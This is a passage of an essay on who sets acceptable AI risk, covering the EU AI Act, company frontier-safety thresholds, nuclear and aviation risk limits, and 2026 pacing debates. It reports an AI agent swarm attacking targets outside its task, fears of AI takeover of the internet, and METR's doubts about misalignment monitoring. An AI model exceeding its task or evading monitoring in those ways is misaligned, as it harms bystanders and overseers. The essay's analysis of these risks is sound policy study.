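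The legislators decided that people's control over their own sexual image mattered more than anyone's freedom to sell or use apps that make fake nudes. They made that choice themselves rather than asking a standards body to find an acceptable rate of such images. Better engineering would not answer the objection to these apps, because a more convincing fake would do its victim more harm.

These bans are strong evidence that a risk-based law leaves room for open choices about values. But legislators may find it easier to state a value when almost everyone shares it. Few people defend nudification apps, whereas each of the two fairness measures has reasonable supporters. Officials and courts will also have to interpret the bans, including how much the maker of a general image generator must do to prevent its misuse.

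### Is the Act based too little on risk?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, makes the opposite complaint. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, he supports regulating AI by its risks but argues that important parts of the Act do not. He says legislators considered harms without properly weighing them against benefits, and fixed the list of high-risk uses in advance with little empirical evidence.

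The Act treats a system that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if it discriminates less than the recruiters it replaces. If the extra duties discourage employers from buying such a system, some applicants will suffer discrimination that it would have prevented. Researchers could test whether a system discriminates less than recruiters by sending both of them matched applications from men and women, which would be more useful than relying on a general belief that algorithms are dangerous.

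Fry (2025) doubts that such evidence is always available. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* argues that the likelihood and impact of some AI harms cannot be calculated, so these harms are strictly cases of uncertainty or ignorance rather than risk. Fry also thinks that official definitions of risk tend to reflect whose interests already count.

Ebers's criticism is compatible with that of Orwat and colleagues. Legislators should want evidence of how often a system rejects suitable women, but that evidence cannot settle whether to compare suitable women with suitable men or all women with all men. Legislators can reasonably put hiring on the high-risk list before the evidence is complete, because losing a fair chance at a job is serious even if it seldom happens. But they are then making a judgement about importance, and calling it a finding about risk makes it harder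 to debate.

### When is the risk from a general-purpose model acceptable?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Companies that don't sign it must show that they comply in some other way.

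The code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one, the provider defines tiers of risk, based on what the model can do, and decides which tier is acceptable. It must justify these criteria and allow a safety margin, and it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, explains that providers also have to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking these risks. All of these people may work for the provider. (Companies' own safety frameworks, which the code builds on, raise wider questions about who should set such limits.)

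One provider might be willing to release a model that gives novices modest help with a cyberattack, while another might not. Both could follow the code's procedure, because it sets no common limit on how much harm the public should have to bear. The code also doesn't require providers to consider whether a model that could replace most office workers is desirable, since none of the four dangers concerns that.

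The Commission's AI Office can challenge a provider's judgement. Providers that sign the code must send the Office their safety framework and a report on each model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, test models, require further safeguards and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission answers to an elected Parliament, but to overrule a provider, its officials have to explain why the provider's limit is too lax without an agreed limit to compare it with. The public may find it hard to follow the argument, because the code requires providers to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

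### Can politicians take the choices back?

The European Parliament and the member states' governments decided which practices the Act forbids, which uses need special care and which rights deserve protection. Companies and standards bodies decide much of what those rights mean in practice, which can matter more to a rejected applicant than the lawmakers' choices.

Politicians can intervene. The Commission can refuse to list a standard, or write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. Parliament and national governments can formally object to a harmonised standard, but the Commission decides how to respond. The Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in March 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose several standards on toy safety.

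All these powers work best when a standard contains a rule that someone can dispute. If the standards leave fairness undefined, as ISO's have done, each provider will build its own definition into its software, and Parliament will have no text to object to. The law could correct this without imposing one measure everywhere, by requiring every provider of a hiring system to publish the measure it chose, its reasons and the results under the main alternatives. If most providers chose equal opportunity, for example, Parliament could debate whether it had meant to protect that kind of fairness.

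## Who decides how much risk AI companies may take?

The EU's code of practice lets each provider decide how much risk from its most capable models is acceptable. The leading developers were already doing this in their own policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish *risk thresholds*, levels of risk or capability beyond which a developer must stop or add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies by then, and all three have since revised them.

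### Thresholds without probabilities

These policies mostly measure what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI. A model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

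Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also began with capability thresholds. Its third version, from February 2026, relies more on regular "risk reports", in which the company argues that the overall danger from its models is low. In that version Anthropic also dropped a promise to hold back any model whose safeguards fell short, arguing that pausing alone might leave less careful developers in the lead.

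| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | Staff, who write a "safety case" arguing that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can check them | The board, which may reverse a decision | The board, which approves changes to the policy | Not spelled out |
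| Acceptable probability of catastrophe | None stated | None stated | None stated |

None of the three policies allows anyone outside the company to overrule these decisions, although a government with legal powers such as the EU's may still intervene.

Deciding whether a model has passed a threshold takes judgement as well as testing. Suppose novices complete 10% of the steps towards a weapon without a model and 25% with its help. Two reviewers could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the model helps "significantly". OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally capable system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully. The risk to the public can therefore depend partly on what a less careful competitor does.

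### How nuclear power and aviation got their figures

Some older industries do have published figures for tolerable risk. In the 1980s, a public inquiry examined plans for a nuclear reactor at Sizewell, on the English coast. Its inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public could judge them. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and invited comments. A second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, then considered the figures, and the regulator issued a revised version in 1992.

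The highest tolerable risk of death was 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public living near any large industrial plant. For a new nuclear power station, the limit for the public was 1 in 100,000 a year. Even below these limits, operators had to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more was grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Officials based the ceiling for workers on the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and made the ceiling for the public ten times stricter because the public had not chosen the danger. These were value judgements rather than the results of a calculation, and nobody voted on them. They had authority because the regulator answered to an elected government, gave its reasons and let opponents challenge them at an inquiry. The process could not guarantee that a plant met the ceiling, since models of reactor accidents later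 proved to have greatly underestimated the risk.

Aviation regulators relied more on experience. They started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these to failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour:

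1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The figure of 100 was an assumption, but the accident rate came from counting crashes, and later crashes could show whether the standard was working. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

As a rough comparison, the 5% median estimate of extinction or disempowerment in Katja Grace's survey works out to about 1 in 2,000 a year if spread evenly over a century. That is five times the British ceiling for a member of the public, which was meant for the death of one person rather than of everyone. In 2001 the British regulator proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, and the survey figure exceeds that too. The 5% is a poorly grounded guess, so it can't show that AI breaks a safety standard. But a company that considers its own risk tolerable can't cite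 an agreed expert estimate below these limits.

### Should governments set the level?

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish two kinds of limit. A capability threshold describes what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk, for example by limiting how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

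They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They therefore advise companies to choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds in the end. This resembles Richard Jeffrey's division of labour, with engineers estimating the risk and regulators deciding how much to accept.

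In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Deepika Raman and colleagues recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for exact estimates, because the evidence is thin and AI is changing quickly. A provisional figure could give people something definite to dispute, as the 1988 paper did at Hinkley Point.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and thresholds. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. But it doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident, so the legislature chose which harms matter and left companies to decide how much risk is tolerable.

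### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, the companies began arguing in public about how fast to develop AI. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had also attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the software-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

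He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

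Part of Amodei's case is technical. Researchers can investigate how quickly AI is improving itself, and whether an extra year or two would make AI safer. Amodei thinks the extra time would help, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to show the faults that researchers need to study.

Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right on both points, slowing down would make a disaster less likely for everyone, but some sick people would die before a cure arrived. Better forecasts would make that tradeoff clearer, but somebody would still have to decide how many years of medical progress to give up for how much safety. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave time for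 public debate. However, his three steps let companies and governments set the pace.

### The White House accord and SAFA

President Donald Trump initially opposed any slowdown and threatened AI companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried one, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* reports (Austin, 2026). On 29 September he brought their leaders to Washington to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as a voluntary agreement with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* reports that the vice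 president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026).

The accord also seems to approve regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. The companies had complained that antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding, hindered such cooperation. But the next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce that law, revealed an investigation into several signatories. An FTC official said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", using the president's abbreviation for superintelligence. Austin concludes that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and threaten any that slows development.

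Auditors can check whether a company's internal controls work, but whether winning a race matters more than extra caution is a value choice, and the administration made it. An elected president has a better claim to make that choice than a company chief. Austin objects that the president made it without legislation, an open process or a public vote, leaving the companies and the public with only his current preference as a guide.

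OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would operate without it. SAFA is planned to launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

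SAFA's planned work is mostly technical. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and turn the companies' voluntary promises into definite practices. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan, the White House had also drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator. The draft stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia objected, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

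SAFA would also decide which models count as "frontier" and so need assessment. Some people in the industry worry that this could shut out competitors, especially developers who release their models for anyone to download. If they are right, SAFA would also be deciding who may compete when it sets a threshold that looks like a measurement.

The model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and SAFA would have no such supervisor. The European bodies that write standards for the AI Act are private too, but the European Commission can refuse to recognise their work. If SAFA set a weak standard, a dissatisfied public would have to persuade Congress to pass a law.

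### "Some bad things happening"

Altman stated a value judgement more openly than most company documents do. In an interview for the first edition of Politico's newsletter and podcast *Decoded*, published on 4 October, he said, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening". His reasons were the technology's benefits and "people having the agency", meaning the freedom to use AI for themselves.

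*Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman would not give up the gains from AI for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. But he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI, from the harm he would accept. He also rejected the idea that one laboratory should hold the technology and share out the gains, calling it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the rules the company proposes would apply only to the most advanced systems. This addressed a worry about the reach of regulation, but not how much harm the world should accept.

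Forecasters could estimate how many scams a freely available model would cause, and economists could estimate its benefits. Neither could show that the benefits justify the scams, particularly if the people who benefit aren't the people who are scammed. A pensioner who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam may gain little from faster software. Austin objects that "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice".

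Altman could fairly answer that every society accepts some harm from useful things, including cars. But legislatures set speed limits and drink-driving rules, and courts decide who pays after a crash. His remark still helps critics, because he named a trade-off they can reject. They have less to argue with in a framework that labels a risk "acceptable" without explaining what makes it worth accepting.

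### METR's doubts about the evidence

Altman's exception assumes that somebody can tell how likely loss of control is. On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July 2026.

METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

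A verdict of "low risk" therefore meant less than it seemed to, even from a company that had invited criticism. The problem was uncertainty in the strict sense, and people who fear a catastrophe more than a delay could read the same report and decide against releasing the models.

The case also shows that outside reviewers can publish their doubts even when they reach a broadly favourable conclusion, as METR did. But readers of the public report could not have checked the monitoring themselves, and METR had no power to stop a release.

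### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to use the same measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gives it 1/3 has a perplexity of 3, so a lower score is better. "Loss", the other common measure, is the logarithm of perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's own figures on 22 November, although they helped competitors see where the company stood.

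On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Ranking human control above superintelligence is a value choice that no measurement could have produced.

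Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Developers first train a model to predict text, then teach it skills such as writing code through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Loss measures only the first stage, so a developer could stay within a limit on loss and keep making its models more capable in the second.

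Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much this matters. Among models that anyone can download, those at a fixed perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones did overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the best models normally gain 10 points a year on a test of ability, a cap on perplexity would still allow about 5. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, or would hold if a cap pushed everyone towards reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. That seems about right on this evidence.

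Pachocki and Kaplan disagreed mainly about a technical question, which further research should help answer. But suppose they agreed that a model with a certain score could do most scientists' work better than the scientists. They would still have to decide whether to build it, how good their monitoring had to be first, and whether the scientists should have any say. Common limits would make these decisions easier to enforce once somebody had the authority to make them.

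Anthropic also proposed a limit on time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), released the same day as OpenAI's proposal, its chief executive outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next. He suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

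Evaluators could say how much they would learn in 14 days and how much in 60. Choosing between the two periods also means deciding how much of a commercial lead to give up for that knowledge. A company that waits alone loses ground to rivals, which may explain the shorter period, whereas a law would delay every company equally.

### The companies' defence

The companies can say that they have been more open than the law required. They publish their thresholds, so outsiders can compare what the companies promise with what they do. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR's review suggests that evaluators can criticise companies publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures that rivals could use. Without these documents, critics would know much less about the companies' value judgements.

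Anthropic has also asked for binding rules. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and thinks companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions, which weakens the suspicion that the company wants regulation mainly to protect itself. But he also argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to do the same. Amodei replies in effect that the danger depends on how people build AI, and that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

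That promise leaves the judgement with Anthropic. Landemore and Tang make a similar point about the evaluators companies engage, who judge them by thresholds "the labs themselves define". They propose a global citizens' assembly as a more credible witness. An evaluator with full access could catch OpenAI breaking its own framework, but could not tell the company that a threshold of thousands of deaths is too high. At Sizewell, by contrast, an inspector from outside the industry asked the regulator to name a figure, and people who lived near the next proposed reactor could contest that figure before anyone built the plant.

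## Does talk of risk push value questions out of the AI debate?

The people near Hinkley Point could contest the regulator's figure, but the figure was still about harm. Some critics of risk framing think constant talk of harm makes it harder to ask what AI is for and who should own it.

If talk of risk pushes value questions out of the AI debate, those questions should appear less often where risk language dominates. Officials might also give them less attention, or listen to them and then decide on other grounds. Testing this requires comparing debates over time or between places, because a debate can contain a lot of risk talk and few value questions without the first having caused the second. Value questions are also hard to count because people may express an objection about power or purpose as a worry about safety, as in the dispute over GM crops.

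### Experiments on competing harms

The best-controlled evidence is about a narrower complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editors wanted "serious discussion about actual risks" instead, so they too were arguing about which harms to discuss.

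*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the complaint on 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between groups.

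The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's average ratings.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
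| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% standard, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they applied a stricter standard. Only the two Study 1 results and the +0.25 in Study 3 clearly met it. The one sign of distraction, the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed it and did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. Every group in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

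This is good evidence that concern about one kind of harm does not reduce concern about another, at least right after people read a few headlines. But it has little bearing on value questions, because the existential and immediate lists both consisted of harms. A participant could rate job losses as very likely without considering whether a life without work would be a good one. Topics may also compete for a parliamentary committee's limited hours even if they don't compete for public concern, which is what the experiments measured.

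Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, mental health and unstable relationships. Concern about unstable relationships is partly about how people ought to live, so talk of harm can sometimes bring value questions into the debate.

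### What OpenAI and the newspapers wrote

Studies that count what people chose to write about come closer to the critics' claim. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those did so just once.

| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
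|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" or "safety" | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| "Risk" | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Benefiting humanity | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| "Ethics" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Talk of risk grew in OpenAI's articles, but it cannot have driven out "ethics", which did not appear in them at all before 2019. Mentions of benefiting humanity, which are closer to a statement of purpose, rose from 4 in 2019 to 18 in 2024, but risk came to take up much more of the space. "Risk" appeared about five times for each of these mentions in 2019 and about 21 times in 2024.

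Word counts also don't reliably show what a text is about. "Policy" reached its highest count in 2017, probably because researchers use the word for the strategy an AI learns in reinforcement learning. A company can also discuss who should benefit from AI without using the word "ethics", which appeared in only 7 of the 52 research articles OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety".

Newspapers focused less on safety. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 online articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the US, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used an OpenAI model to find reported harms and sort them into seven categories, after checking its sorting against their own on a sample of 300. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. Among the American articles that reported harms, 37.3%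 covered social, economic or environmental damage and 20.0% covered failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems. The category that includes loss of human agency was the least common, at 9.3% across all six countries.

Allaham and colleagues counted only harms, so that low figure doesn't necessarily support the critics. An article on whether a town should welcome a data centre would have counted as a report of environmental damage or not at all.

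Some of the harm categories included conflicts over values. Right-leaning American outlets reported that the government might misuse AI to "make AI woke", while left-leaning ones feared that someone would use it to spread far-right ideas. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* argues that public engagement with AI, as it appears in the media, is largely a displaced form of political conflict. If so, talk of risk often includes disputes over values, and the danger is that officials then leave those disputes to engineers.

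People have also kept publicly debating how fast to develop AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They found three main debates: how people should build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it, especially whether to speed up or slow down. Their method identifies the debates but does not measure whether one shrank because another grew.

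Another study suggests that the public may lose influence when debate about AI becomes too general. For *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) asked experts in Britain, France, Germany and Canada to name the most important AI controversies of 2012 to 2022. Many concerned a particular use, such as image recognition in a certain workplace. Controversies about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, covered many more topics but were less closely connected to each. Poletti and colleagues think disputes about particular uses are better for democracy because they involve organised groups with a definite stake. For example, parents can campaign against their school's software, but they have no obvious opponent when the dispute is about generative AI as a whole. In "On the controversiality of AI", the introduction to a journal's special issue, Noortje Marres and three co-editors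 also argue that a public controversy can limit participation as well as open it up, according to the summary in Human-IST's *Big Data & Society* (2025).

### What senators heard

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony by theme. Industry witnesses, and then senators, kept returning to three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead because they promote American values.

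Witnesses did talk about danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". But when the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, discussed the experts who wanted a pause, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush. He treated AI as inevitable rather than arguing that the risk was too small to justify a pause. If AI is inevitable, a senator has no reason to ask either whether it is safe enough to build or whether people want it.

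Risk language narrowed the discussion in one exchange. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She said this would let Congress reduce risks without hindering innovation. Under this approach, Congress also would not have to consider whether companies should build a given kind of AI at all.

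Leach was looking for ideas that serve the industry, and gives examples of each theme without counting how often it came up. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for witnesses, with 21 in one place and "ten of sixteen" from industry in another. It shows that witnesses made these arguments and senators repeated them, but not how much of the 15 hours the arguments took up.

Leach compares the hearings with an older case that Langdon Winner described. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, and an estimated 32,000 people lost their jobs. A farm workers' organisation sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people saw the machine's opponents as "antitechnology". The workers were asking who gained from the machine, and a general faith in progress was enough for others to dismiss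 the question, without any risk assessment.

Governments also differ in what they do with the concerns they collect. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines three public consultations on AI. In the US, officials asked for comments on open-source AI, but their report on its risks did not show what people had said or how the comments had affected the conclusions. Australia's government linked comments to specific actions, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Both governments asked about dangers and how to control them, so risk language alone cannot explain why one was more responsive. But Australia's response still dealt with safeguards, and appointing experts to design them does not address an objection to a system's purpose.

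### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* compares one text from each of three camps in the AI debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless governments intervene, and calls for an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* celebrates growth and treats regulation as an obstacle to it. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on people whom technology already harms, and defends the right to refuse to build a system. According to the paper, each text presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its own remedy, which leaves little room for other policies.

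Three texts cannot show how common these views are, or even whether each is typical of its camp. People write manifestos to sound certain, so unsurprisingly all three do. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows how such ideas reach policymakers.

In his manifesto, Andreessen dismisses concerns about equality and ethics in the name of progress, which shows that value questions can be pushed aside even when the argument isn't about managing risk. MIRI's text better supports the critics, because it puts survival first and leaves the question of a good society until later.

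The paper also cites a much larger study by Bakiner (2023) of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act. Respondents disagreed openly about how AI relates to society and how far the law should steer technology, even though the draft was a risk-based law. That does not mean lawmakers acted on what they said.

### Whose values are in "existential risk"?

The definition of a risk can also contain a hidden value judgement. The term *existential risk* usually covers human extinction and other permanent disasters of similar importance. "Risk" is a loose term here, since nobody has firm probabilities for most of these disasters. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the methods for studying such risks were not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm.

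*Democratising Risk*, in its later book version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), traces the field's most influential approach to three beliefs. *Transhumanism* holds that there is value in enhanced humans or the beings that might succeed them. *Total utilitarianism* holds that people should aim for the largest possible sum of wellbeing, which they can increase by creating more happy people. *Strong longtermism* holds that effects on the distant future should sometimes decide what people do today. In early work that reflects these beliefs, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach full technological development as an existential catastrophe. That definition would apply even if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology.

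These beliefs can change the result of a calculation enormously. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future. If all of them count equally, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth

10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup>,

or 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. Someone who counts only today's 8 billion people gets 8,000 lives from the same reduction.

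Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share all three beliefs. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and the field receives disproportionate support from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp think this affects the advice that governments receive. For instance, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next century but recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions, to study the causes of extinction separately from which futures are worth having, and to let citizens deliberate about which dangers to accept.

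One reply is that wanting to avoid human extinction requires no unusual ethics, since extinction would kill everyone alive. Cremer and Kemp largely agree, and write that there is a "strong case" for different theories of value to be concerned about it. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it would prevent future lives. Their objection is therefore strongest against definitions of existential risk that include lost potential, and much weaker against the fear that AI might kill everyone.

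Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the field's advice is also out of date. MIRI now wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and the signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement made public buy-in a condition for lifting their proposed ban. An unrepresentative group may still be right about how dangerous AI is, and Cremer and Kemp accept that representativeness does not show whether a moral view is correct.

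But people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about what to sacrifice to make it less likely. As Cremer and Kemp describe it, Bostrom has argued for extreme, worldwide surveillance to guard against catastrophic inventions. Someone might reasonably prefer a slightly higher chance of disaster to living under such surveillance. No one can settle that choice by studying extinction, and here the case for involving more people seems strong.

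### Risk talk or the race?

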